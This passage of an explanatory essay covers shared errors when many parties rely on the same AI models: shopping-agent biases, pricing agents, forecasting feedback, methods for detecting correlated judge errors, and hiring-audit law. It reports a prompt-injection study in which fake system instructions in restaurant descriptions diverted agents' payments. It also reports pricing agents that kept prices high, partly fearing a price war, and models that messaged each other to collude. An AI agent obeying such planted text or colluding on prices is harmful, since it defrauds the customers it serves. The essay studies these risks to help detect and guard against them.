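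Wording can have a similar effect. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agents without inventing any features. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. Models' general preference for machine-written descriptions may explain some of these gains.

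An update to a shared model also reaches every buyer at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and the products' market shares changed substantially. A seller could therefore lose customers suddenly without having changed anything.

In a later poster for the project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues list newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and describe the same general pattern. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, which used a different shopping site, also found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges shift agents' choices substantially and predictably.

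Agents would probably crowd toward the same products less if real buyers told them what they wanted. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and prioritize price, the Overall Pick badge mattered much less. People with different budgets and needs would also send their agents toward different products.

### Taking the first offer

Agents in the Magentic market can also choose badly because they stop looking too early. Bansal and colleagues created markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, and tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Every model favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. The paper's headline figure is a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replied first, but in the mildest case the advantage was 4.5-fold, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor's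 offer 60% of the time and the third's 13.3%.

Accepting the first offer isn't always a mistake. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in this test were identical too, waiting would have gained the customer nothing. Evidence that agents choose worse when they have more options comes from a separate experiment, which scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

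Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, a complete order for $18 is worth 40 − 18 = $22 to the customer. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the same order is worth −$18.

When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. The researchers suspect that a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, some of which reply early and win the sale.

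Using a mixture of models would not remove this problem, since all of them favored early offers. This bias would also push businesses to compete on speed. A restaurant that replies in one second could outsell a better or cheaper one that takes ten, so owners would have a reason to spend money on faster software instead of better food.

Models differed much more in their responses to deliberate manipulation. The researchers gave some restaurants descriptions containing fake system instructions that told agents to choose that restaurant. Agents using GPT-4o or the smaller open models often sent every payment to the manipulative restaurants, but the attacks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If 60 of 100 customers used a vulnerable model and the other 40 used a resistant one, a single description could mislead the agents of all 60 but would have little effect on the rest.

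### High prices: collusion or a shared mistake?

When the sellers' agents also set prices, customers can pay too much even if their own agents choose well. One possible reason is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Another is that the sellers' agents make the same mistake, such as underestimating how many customers they would gain by charging less.

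Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent knew its own costs, sales and profits, and saw both firms' recent prices. The agents could not communicate and were instructed to maximize long-run profit. Some agents got a prompt that repeated the importance of profit, while others were told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

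With a production cost of 1, the competitive price is 1.47. At that price, neither firm can raise its profit in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Agents with the undercutting prompt settled at an average of 1.69, and those with the profit prompt charged considerably more. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, and the average price was 1.79.

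At 1.79, each firm earns about 32.5 per round. According to the paper's demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.61 while its rival stayed at 1.79 would earn about 36. The high price alone can't show whether an agent passes up that extra profit because it fears retaliation or because it hasn't noticed the opportunity.

Fish and colleagues have good evidence that concern about a price war partly explains the agents' pricing. The agents wrote notes for their future selves. Replacing these notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war raised prices by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038, so losing the original notes can't alone explain the change. When asked, the agents with the profit prompt also correctly answered that lower prices usually sell more.

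The agents' responses to each other are weaker evidence. With the profit prompt, an agent's price was about 0.10 higher after a round in which its rival's price was 1.00 higher. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. But ordinary competition also makes a firm raise its price when its rival does. In this market, a firm that cared only about the current round's profit would raise its price by about 0.4 if its rival's price rose by 1.00, more than the agents did.

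Some results look more like mistakes. Agents with the profit prompt sometimes charged more than the monopoly price, which lowers profits for both firms. The researchers also told agents with the undercutting prompt to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory this should weaken collusion, because an immediate gain from cutting prices then matters more than a future price war, but the average price stayed at 1.69.

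The experiment therefore supports a mixture of the two explanations. A few further tests would separate them more clearly:

| Test | If the agents share a mistake | If they tacitly collude |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the rival's prices and profits | Prices stay high | Prices fall, since neither firm can tell when to punish the other |
| Fix the rival's price at the competitive level | The agent still charges too much | The agent cuts its price to compete |
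| Give both agents the exact demand formula | Prices fall | Prices stay high |
| Force one agent to cut its price for one round | The other responds no more than ordinary competition would suggest | The other cuts sharply for a few rounds, then raises its price again |

Pairing agents that run on different models would show how much the high prices depend on sharing a model. Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts and still got high prices, but both agents used GPT-4. They also cite follow-up work in which Claude and Gemini models charged high prices to varying degrees, so choosing another company's model may not prevent this.

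Collusion is easier to tell apart from a shared mistake when it makes agents behave differently from one another. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market among themselves, whereas a shared mistake would more naturally lead them all to the same product. Messages between agents can be even clearer evidence. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate and did so to collude.

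### Forecasts that move the price

In financial markets, a shared forecast can change the price it is meant to predict. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, studied this by repeating an earlier laboratory experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. Six agents predicted a price in each of 50 rounds, and their average forecast helped determine it. Apart from a small random change, the price was

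(20/21) × (average forecast + 3) in one kind of market

(20/21) × (123 − average forecast) in the other

In the first market, higher forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy shares they expect to become more valuable. In the second, higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect high prices plant more and create a surplus. The price stays at 60 in both markets if everyone predicts 60.

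| Forecasts | Price if higher forecasts raise it | Price if higher forecasts lower it |
|---|---|---|
| All six predict 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Three predict 50 and three predict 70 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| All six predict 70 | 69.5 | 50.5 |

When the forecasts err in opposite directions, the errors cancel out and the price stays at 60. When all six agents predict 70, their shared error moves the price. In the investors' market, the price then nearly matches the forecast, so the agents see little sign that they have overvalued the asset. In the farmers' market, the forecast misses the price by almost 20, so the agents see their error immediately.

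The models' prices moved back and forth but approached 60 quickly in the farmers' market and more slowly in the investors' market. People had shown a similar difference. The models' forecasting strategies varied less than people's did, even though the settings that best matched human behavior included a lot of randomness in the models' answers. But all six agents in a market used the same model, so the study can't show whether a mixture of models would have been as varied as a group of people.

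The earlier finding that forecasting errors were correlated at 0.77 across different companies' models suggests mixing those models might not help much. If 100 forecasters' errors each had a standard deviation of 10 and were independent, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of 1. At a correlation of 0.77, it would be 8.8. But some of that correlation came from events that surprised every model, and investors don't all act on their forecasts in the same way.

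Financial regulators have also worried about collusion between trading systems. Fish and colleagues cite a concern Gary Gensler raised as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI algorithms might cooperate to benefit a few sophisticated speculators at other investors' expense. Herding is a different danger. If many funds rely on the same few models, one mistaken forecast could lead them all to sell at once and lose money.

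### Does competition reward being different?

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that AI-driven sameness is unlikely to last where producers compete. Producers competing for customers or attention benefit from offering something new, so competitive markets in his mathematical model favor a variety of AI models. An AI model that does best on a benchmark may be worth little in such a market if its output is similar to everyone else's.

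Suppose 60 of 100 customers will buy only plain posters and the other 40 only colorful ones. Two designers use the same model, which makes plain posters, so each sells 30. A designer who switches to a model that makes colorful posters will sell 40. If 70 customers wanted plain posters, each designer would sell 35 and could sell only 30 by switching, so both would keep the same model. With a third designer, each would sell only about 23 plain posters, so one would gain by switching to colorful ones.

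The pricing experiment gives this argument some support. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the undercutting prompt with one given the profit prompt, the undercutting agent earned more. A firm may therefore have a reason to give its agent different instructions from those its competitors use, and customers would benefit from the lower prices.

In the forecasting experiment, competition for accuracy rewards agreement in the investors' market and disagreement in the farmers' market. Agents earn up to 1,300 points per round, and a forecast that misses the price by 7 or more earns nothing. If five agents in the investors' market predict 70 and one predicts 60, the price will be about 67.9. The five will earn about 1,187 points each and the sixth will earn none, even though 60 is the asset's underlying value. In the farmers' market, an agent that predicts 52 when the others predict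 70 will earn about 1,250 points, and the others will earn none.

Employers can face a similar incentive to conform. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, each of two firms may do best by using the shared algorithm, even if both would be better off if neither used it.

Buyers have even less reason to use a different model from everyone else. In the space heater example, each person's risk is 10% whether or not the other 99 use the same agent, so nobody gains by switching to an equally accurate model. Switching can help when goods are scarce. If 100 agents try to book the same ten hotel rooms, 90 of their users will have to look elsewhere, while someone whose agent picks an equally good hotel across the street will get a room on the first try.

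## Finding shared errors in a system that is running

When every shopper's agent makes the same mistake, each shopper sees only their own bad purchase. The company that runs the agents can see the pattern only if it keeps the right records.

| Record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Every checker's verdict on every item | Totals can't show whether two checkers missed the same errors |
| The exact version of each model | An update can change the verdicts without anyone noticing |
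| The writer of each item, whether a model or a person | A judge may miss one writer's errors more often than another's |
| Human verdicts on a random sample, including items that every checker accepted | Errors that every checker missed appear nowhere else |

It is easy to neglect to record model versions. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course ran the same models on overlapping sets of questions, but nobody logged the exact versions. The researchers could not tell whether an update had affected the results, so they had to repeat part of the experiment with known versions.

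Human review is the expensive part of finding shared errors. A company can save money by having people check only the items on which its AI judges disagree, but they will then never see an error that all the judges missed. People can find those errors by checking a random sample of the items that all the judges accepted. If they check 300 and find no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such items are wrong. With 100,000 accepted items, almost 1,000 could still be wrong.

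A company that drops unclear cases from its sample will overstate how well its AI judge agrees with people. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of paired comparisons, but scored only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They attribute such gaps to the correction, but it probably explains only part of this one, since 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The 84.9% also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

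Running a judge twice cannot replace human verdicts, because the judge can repeat the same error. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, yet it favored one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would have chosen each position about half the time.

### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to plant known errors and record which ones each checker misses. Suppose a publisher puts 200 errors into articles, and two checkers miss 30 each. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 200 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 4.5 errors on average, and more than 8 only about 2% of the time. If the same 18 errors get past both, the overlap is strong. The second checker misses 15% of all the errors but 60% of those the first one missed, which is a correlation of 0.53 in the joint failure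 formula.

Those 18 errors would do the same damage whatever the reason for the overlap, but the remedy depends on the reason. If the two checkers are unusually alike, replacing one should help. If the errors are hard for any model, a replacement will miss them too. The publisher therefore has to compare the checkers on errors of similar difficulty:

| Difficulty of the 200 errors | Errors each checker misses | Expected joint misses if independent at each level |
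|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 30 of 200 | 4.5 |
| 100 easy and 100 hard | 2 easy and 28 hard | 7.9 |
| 150 very easy and 50 very hard | None of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones | 18 |

In the last row, difficulty alone accounts for all 18 joint misses.

The publisher can't use the two checkers' own results to decide which errors are hard, because that would hide the overlap it wants to measure. It could use the share of other models that miss each error, which tests whether these two are more alike than most. But if every model has the same blind spot, those errors will count as hard. Measuring difficulty by the share of people who miss each error still shows such a blind spot, so both measures are worth using.

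The better the checkers are, the more errors the publisher needs to plant. If each checker misses only 3%, 200 planted errors will produce about six misses per checker, too few to measure precisely how much the misses overlap. The publisher would need about 1,000 errors to get 30 misses from each.

The source of the errors matters even more. Errors invented for the test may make the checkers look too good because of the blind spot that Tsui measured, so the writing model's real mistakes are better test material. The publisher can collect mistakes that readers or editors found after the checkers had approved an article, put them back into the text and test new checkers on them. This method still misses any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed.

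### Crossing writers with judges

Planting errors shows whether two judges miss the same ones. To find out whether a judge tends to miss the errors a particular writer makes, a company can use a crossed design, in which every judge reviews every writer's work and both groups include people. In the invented example below, people have confirmed a set of errors by each writer, and the table gives the share that each judge accepted.

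| Who made the errors | Judge A | Judge B | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 22% | 16% |
| Model B | 20% | 38% | 17% |
| People | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Judge A runs on model A and judge B on model B. Each judge accepts its own model's errors 18 percentage points more often than the other judge accepts those same errors. A difference in general leniency can't explain this, because the more lenient judge would accept more errors from both models.

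The human row and column show a smaller problem. Each AI judge accepts the other model's errors 5 to 7 percentage points more often than it accepts people's errors. For human judges, the gap is only 1 or 2 points. The difference suggests that the two models share a blind spot, which switching from one to the other would not remove. Without human writers and judges for comparison, the models' errors would have looked only a little harder to catch than average.

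A gap of 5 points could easily arise by chance with 200 errors per writer, so the company would need at least 1,000 errors per writer to rely on a gap that size. Collecting the judges' verdicts takes little work, but people have to confirm every error. Kim and colleagues similarly advise anyone who uses a model to estimate other models' accuracy to calibrate the results separately for each pair of judge and judged model, using known correct answers.

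Employers rarely know which tool an applicant used. They can make test résumés by giving several writing models the same notes, but the results won't cover tools they didn't try.

### Changing the style and keeping the facts

A judge that accepts a false claim in smooth prose may have missed the error, or it may have noticed a weakness and liked the writing enough to overlook it. Rewriting the text can separate the two. The hospital records clerk's résumé, which claimed two years of experience when the dates added up to five months, could appear in four versions:

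| Score out of 100 | Machine-written style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Summary claims five months | 74 | 66 |
| Summary claims two years | 82 | 74 |

In these invented scores, the judge gives a summary 8 more points for the machine-written style, whichever claim it makes. It also gives 8 more points for the false claim in either style, so it is not checking the claim against the dates. Rewriting every résumé in a plain style before scoring would remove the advantage of style, but the judge would still reward the false claim.

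The test works only if the rewriting changes only the style. A model asked to do this may drop a fact or make a vague claim more specific, so someone has to compare the versions. The model may also impose its own style, which is a reason to have a person rewrite some of the texts. Having the original model reword its own text is a useful control. If that rewording alone moves the score by 5 points, a change of 8 points in the main test means much less. If the plain versions are harder to follow, the judge's preference for the others may be justified.

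A related test keeps the wording of each question but changes the order of the answer options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* did this with 48 multiple-choice science questions. The content of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer stayed the same across the orderings on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Shuffling also lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions part of that drop could be chance. Both models tend to avoid option D, so a company that never shuffled the options could mistake agreement caused by an option's position for agreement about its content.

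### Why two reviewers' counts can mislead

Software teams sometimes want to know how many defects remain after a review. One method comes from biologists, who estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With two reviewers, the formula is

estimated total = (defects found by A × defects found by B) / defects found by both

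Suppose reviewers A and B each find 40 defects, and 32 of these are found by both. A therefore found 32 of B's 40, or 80%. If A finds 80% of all defects, then A's own 40 are 80% of the total, so the total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. Together the reviewers found 48, which leaves two that neither found.

Now suppose the program has another 30 defects that neither reviewer can see. The true total is then 80 and 32 defects remain, but the reviewers' counts are the same, so the formula gives the same estimate. It treats B's finds as a fair sample of all defects, even though B can't find any of these 30.

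The more alike the reviewers are, the more the formula underestimates the number of defects. Two identical reviewers would find the same 40 defects, so the formula would give a total of 40, with none remaining. If the reviewers have different specialties, the formula overestimates. With 40 finds each and only 10 in common, it gives 160, even if the true total is 80.

Having a human tester run the program is a different kind of check, and it can expose errors the reviewers share. Suppose the tester finds 20 defects, and only 12 of them are among the reviewers' 48. The reviewers then seem to have found 60% of the total, which gives an estimate of 48 / 0.6 = 80 defects. This estimate is still too low if the tester misses some of the same defects as both reviewers, so it is best read as a minimum.

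### Spotting a hidden common origin

A company that buys checkers from two vendors may be getting the same model twice. It can detect this by looking for wrong answers that both checkers give, just as a teacher suspects copying when two exam papers contain the same odd mistakes.

In the clearest case, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Both models missed about 22% of the test's questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose different wrong options on only about four of them. With that many shared errors, an average pair of models on that test would have differed on more than 1,200. A buyer who chose these two models because they came from different companies would have gained almost no protection against shared errors.

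Wrong answers that few other models give are the best evidence that two models are related. If unrelated models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, two of them have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of matching on 20 such questions in a row. If they match only 10% of the time, the chance of matching on just five questions is 1 in 100,000. Both figures assume that matches on different questions are independent. A buyer comparing two products should therefore check their mistakes against those of many other models, and give most weight to the mistakes that few of the others make.

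Two products' answers could match almost perfectly because one product is a copy of the other, because both come from a third model, or because a fault in the test records duplicated the answers, and the match alone isn't enough to tell which. Two models can also share much of their training text and still differ on most of their errors, so a low match doesn't prove that they are independent.

Shared models are easier to detect in screening tools that give the same applicant the same score every time. If two such tools gave identical scores across a varied set of test applicants, that would be strong evidence that they use the same model. Bommasani and colleagues had vendor records, so they could look for shared model IDs. They found 142 pairs of employers with at least one model in common, and they note that the true number could be higher if one model had several IDs.

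### Agreement as a sign of confidence

A running system produces far more verdicts than people can check. One shortcut is to trust an answer when several models, or several attempts by one model, agree on it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested this with 265,000 answers to hard science questions and competition math problems. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the study checked whether the most common answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of the attempts gave it.

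Agreement and correctness went together in every test, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The science questions show how little a high level of agreement can mean:

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when at least 80% of attempts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |

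GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on more than three-quarters of its results, so accepting only those results would have filtered out few of its mistakes. Agreement was a better guide for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the Claude figures come from just 48 questions with ten attempts each. The GPT models date from 2025, but the Claude results suggest that a newer or larger model can have the same problem.

Asking another company's model helps only partly. The overlap between the errors of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 could have been chance, but there was stronger evidence that two smaller Claude models shared errors with GPT-4.1 more often than chance would explain. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed (67%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14 (71%). The rates expected by chance, after allowing for the answer letters each model tends to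 choose, were 31% and 38%. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions, and 6 to 10 of those shared answers were wrong. The answer key may be wrong in a few cases.

Agreement among a model's attempts is still useful for deciding when to stop. In a simulation, stopping as soon as the attempts reached a consensus used 60% fewer attempts and left the error rate unchanged. A company can also track how often its judges disagree. If disagreement suddenly falls after an update, the judges may have become more accurate or more alike, and having people judge a new sample will show which.

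### What the required audits measure

According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, so it can't detect shared errors. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to two employers, and each employer's tool selects half of every group. Both tools get a perfect audit result. If the tools select independently, both reject about 250 of the same people. If they rank people identically, both reject the same 500, but the audit results are the same. Neither audit measures whether the rejected applicants could have done the job.

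The law may also miss some of the bias it targets. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and that its example appears to merge all the positions. Combining positions hid the racial gaps in the pymetrics data.

Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In September 2026, the city announced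 a research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Better enforcement would produce more bias audits, but they would still measure only selection rates.

The European Union's AI Act classes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which gives both the vendor and the employer legal duties. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amending law has postponed them until at least December 2, 2027. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that their methods could help companies manage risk under the Act. A single employer could use planted errors or a crossed design for this purpose, but it can't tell from its own records how the same applicants fare elsewhere.

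Two US state laws could supply some of the missing evidence, although neither was designed to. From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell applicants the trade name of the tool they use, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). Researchers could collect these notices to see how many employers rely on the same product, but products with different trade names can use the same underlying model. Colorado's law is due to take effect in January 2027, but a federal court has put enforcement on hold. It would let people who receive an adverse decision correct their data and ask for human review. Those reviews would expose some real screening errors, but only among people who asked for one.

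### Linking records across employers

To measure joint rejection, researchers have to match applicants across different employers' records. They need at least a table with a code for each applicant, the position, the date, the model version and the decision. Names aren't necessary if every employer or vendor converts them into codes in the same way, though a detailed job history can still identify someone. Researchers can then use the rejection rate for each position to calculate the independence baseline and compare it with the number of people rejected everywhere. To find out how many of those rejections were mistakes, they would also need human assessments of a sample of applicants.

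US agencies don't collect data that link one person's applications to different employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the workforce reports large employers file contain only anonymous totals, so nobody can link them by person. They suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain records from vendors, who may already hold the results of one person's applications to many employers. Agencies could use these records to measure exclusion by one vendor's models, but measuring it across vendors would require several of them to use the same codes for applicants.

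Pymetrics voluntarily gave Bommasani and colleagues its data, under an agreement that protected its confidential information but gave it no power to edit or block the research. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, so they ask legislators to consider requiring access for researchers. The EU already requires such access from online platforms with at least 45 million users there.

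Applicants could also provide the records themselves. WilmerHale describes a September 2026 settlement that requires the delivery company DoorDash to set up a system that lets its workers send trip information directly to New York City's enforcement agency. A similar system for job seekers could link one person's applications without the employers' cooperation. But people with many rejections would be most likely to take part, so the agency would still need each position's overall rejection rate from the employer or vendor.
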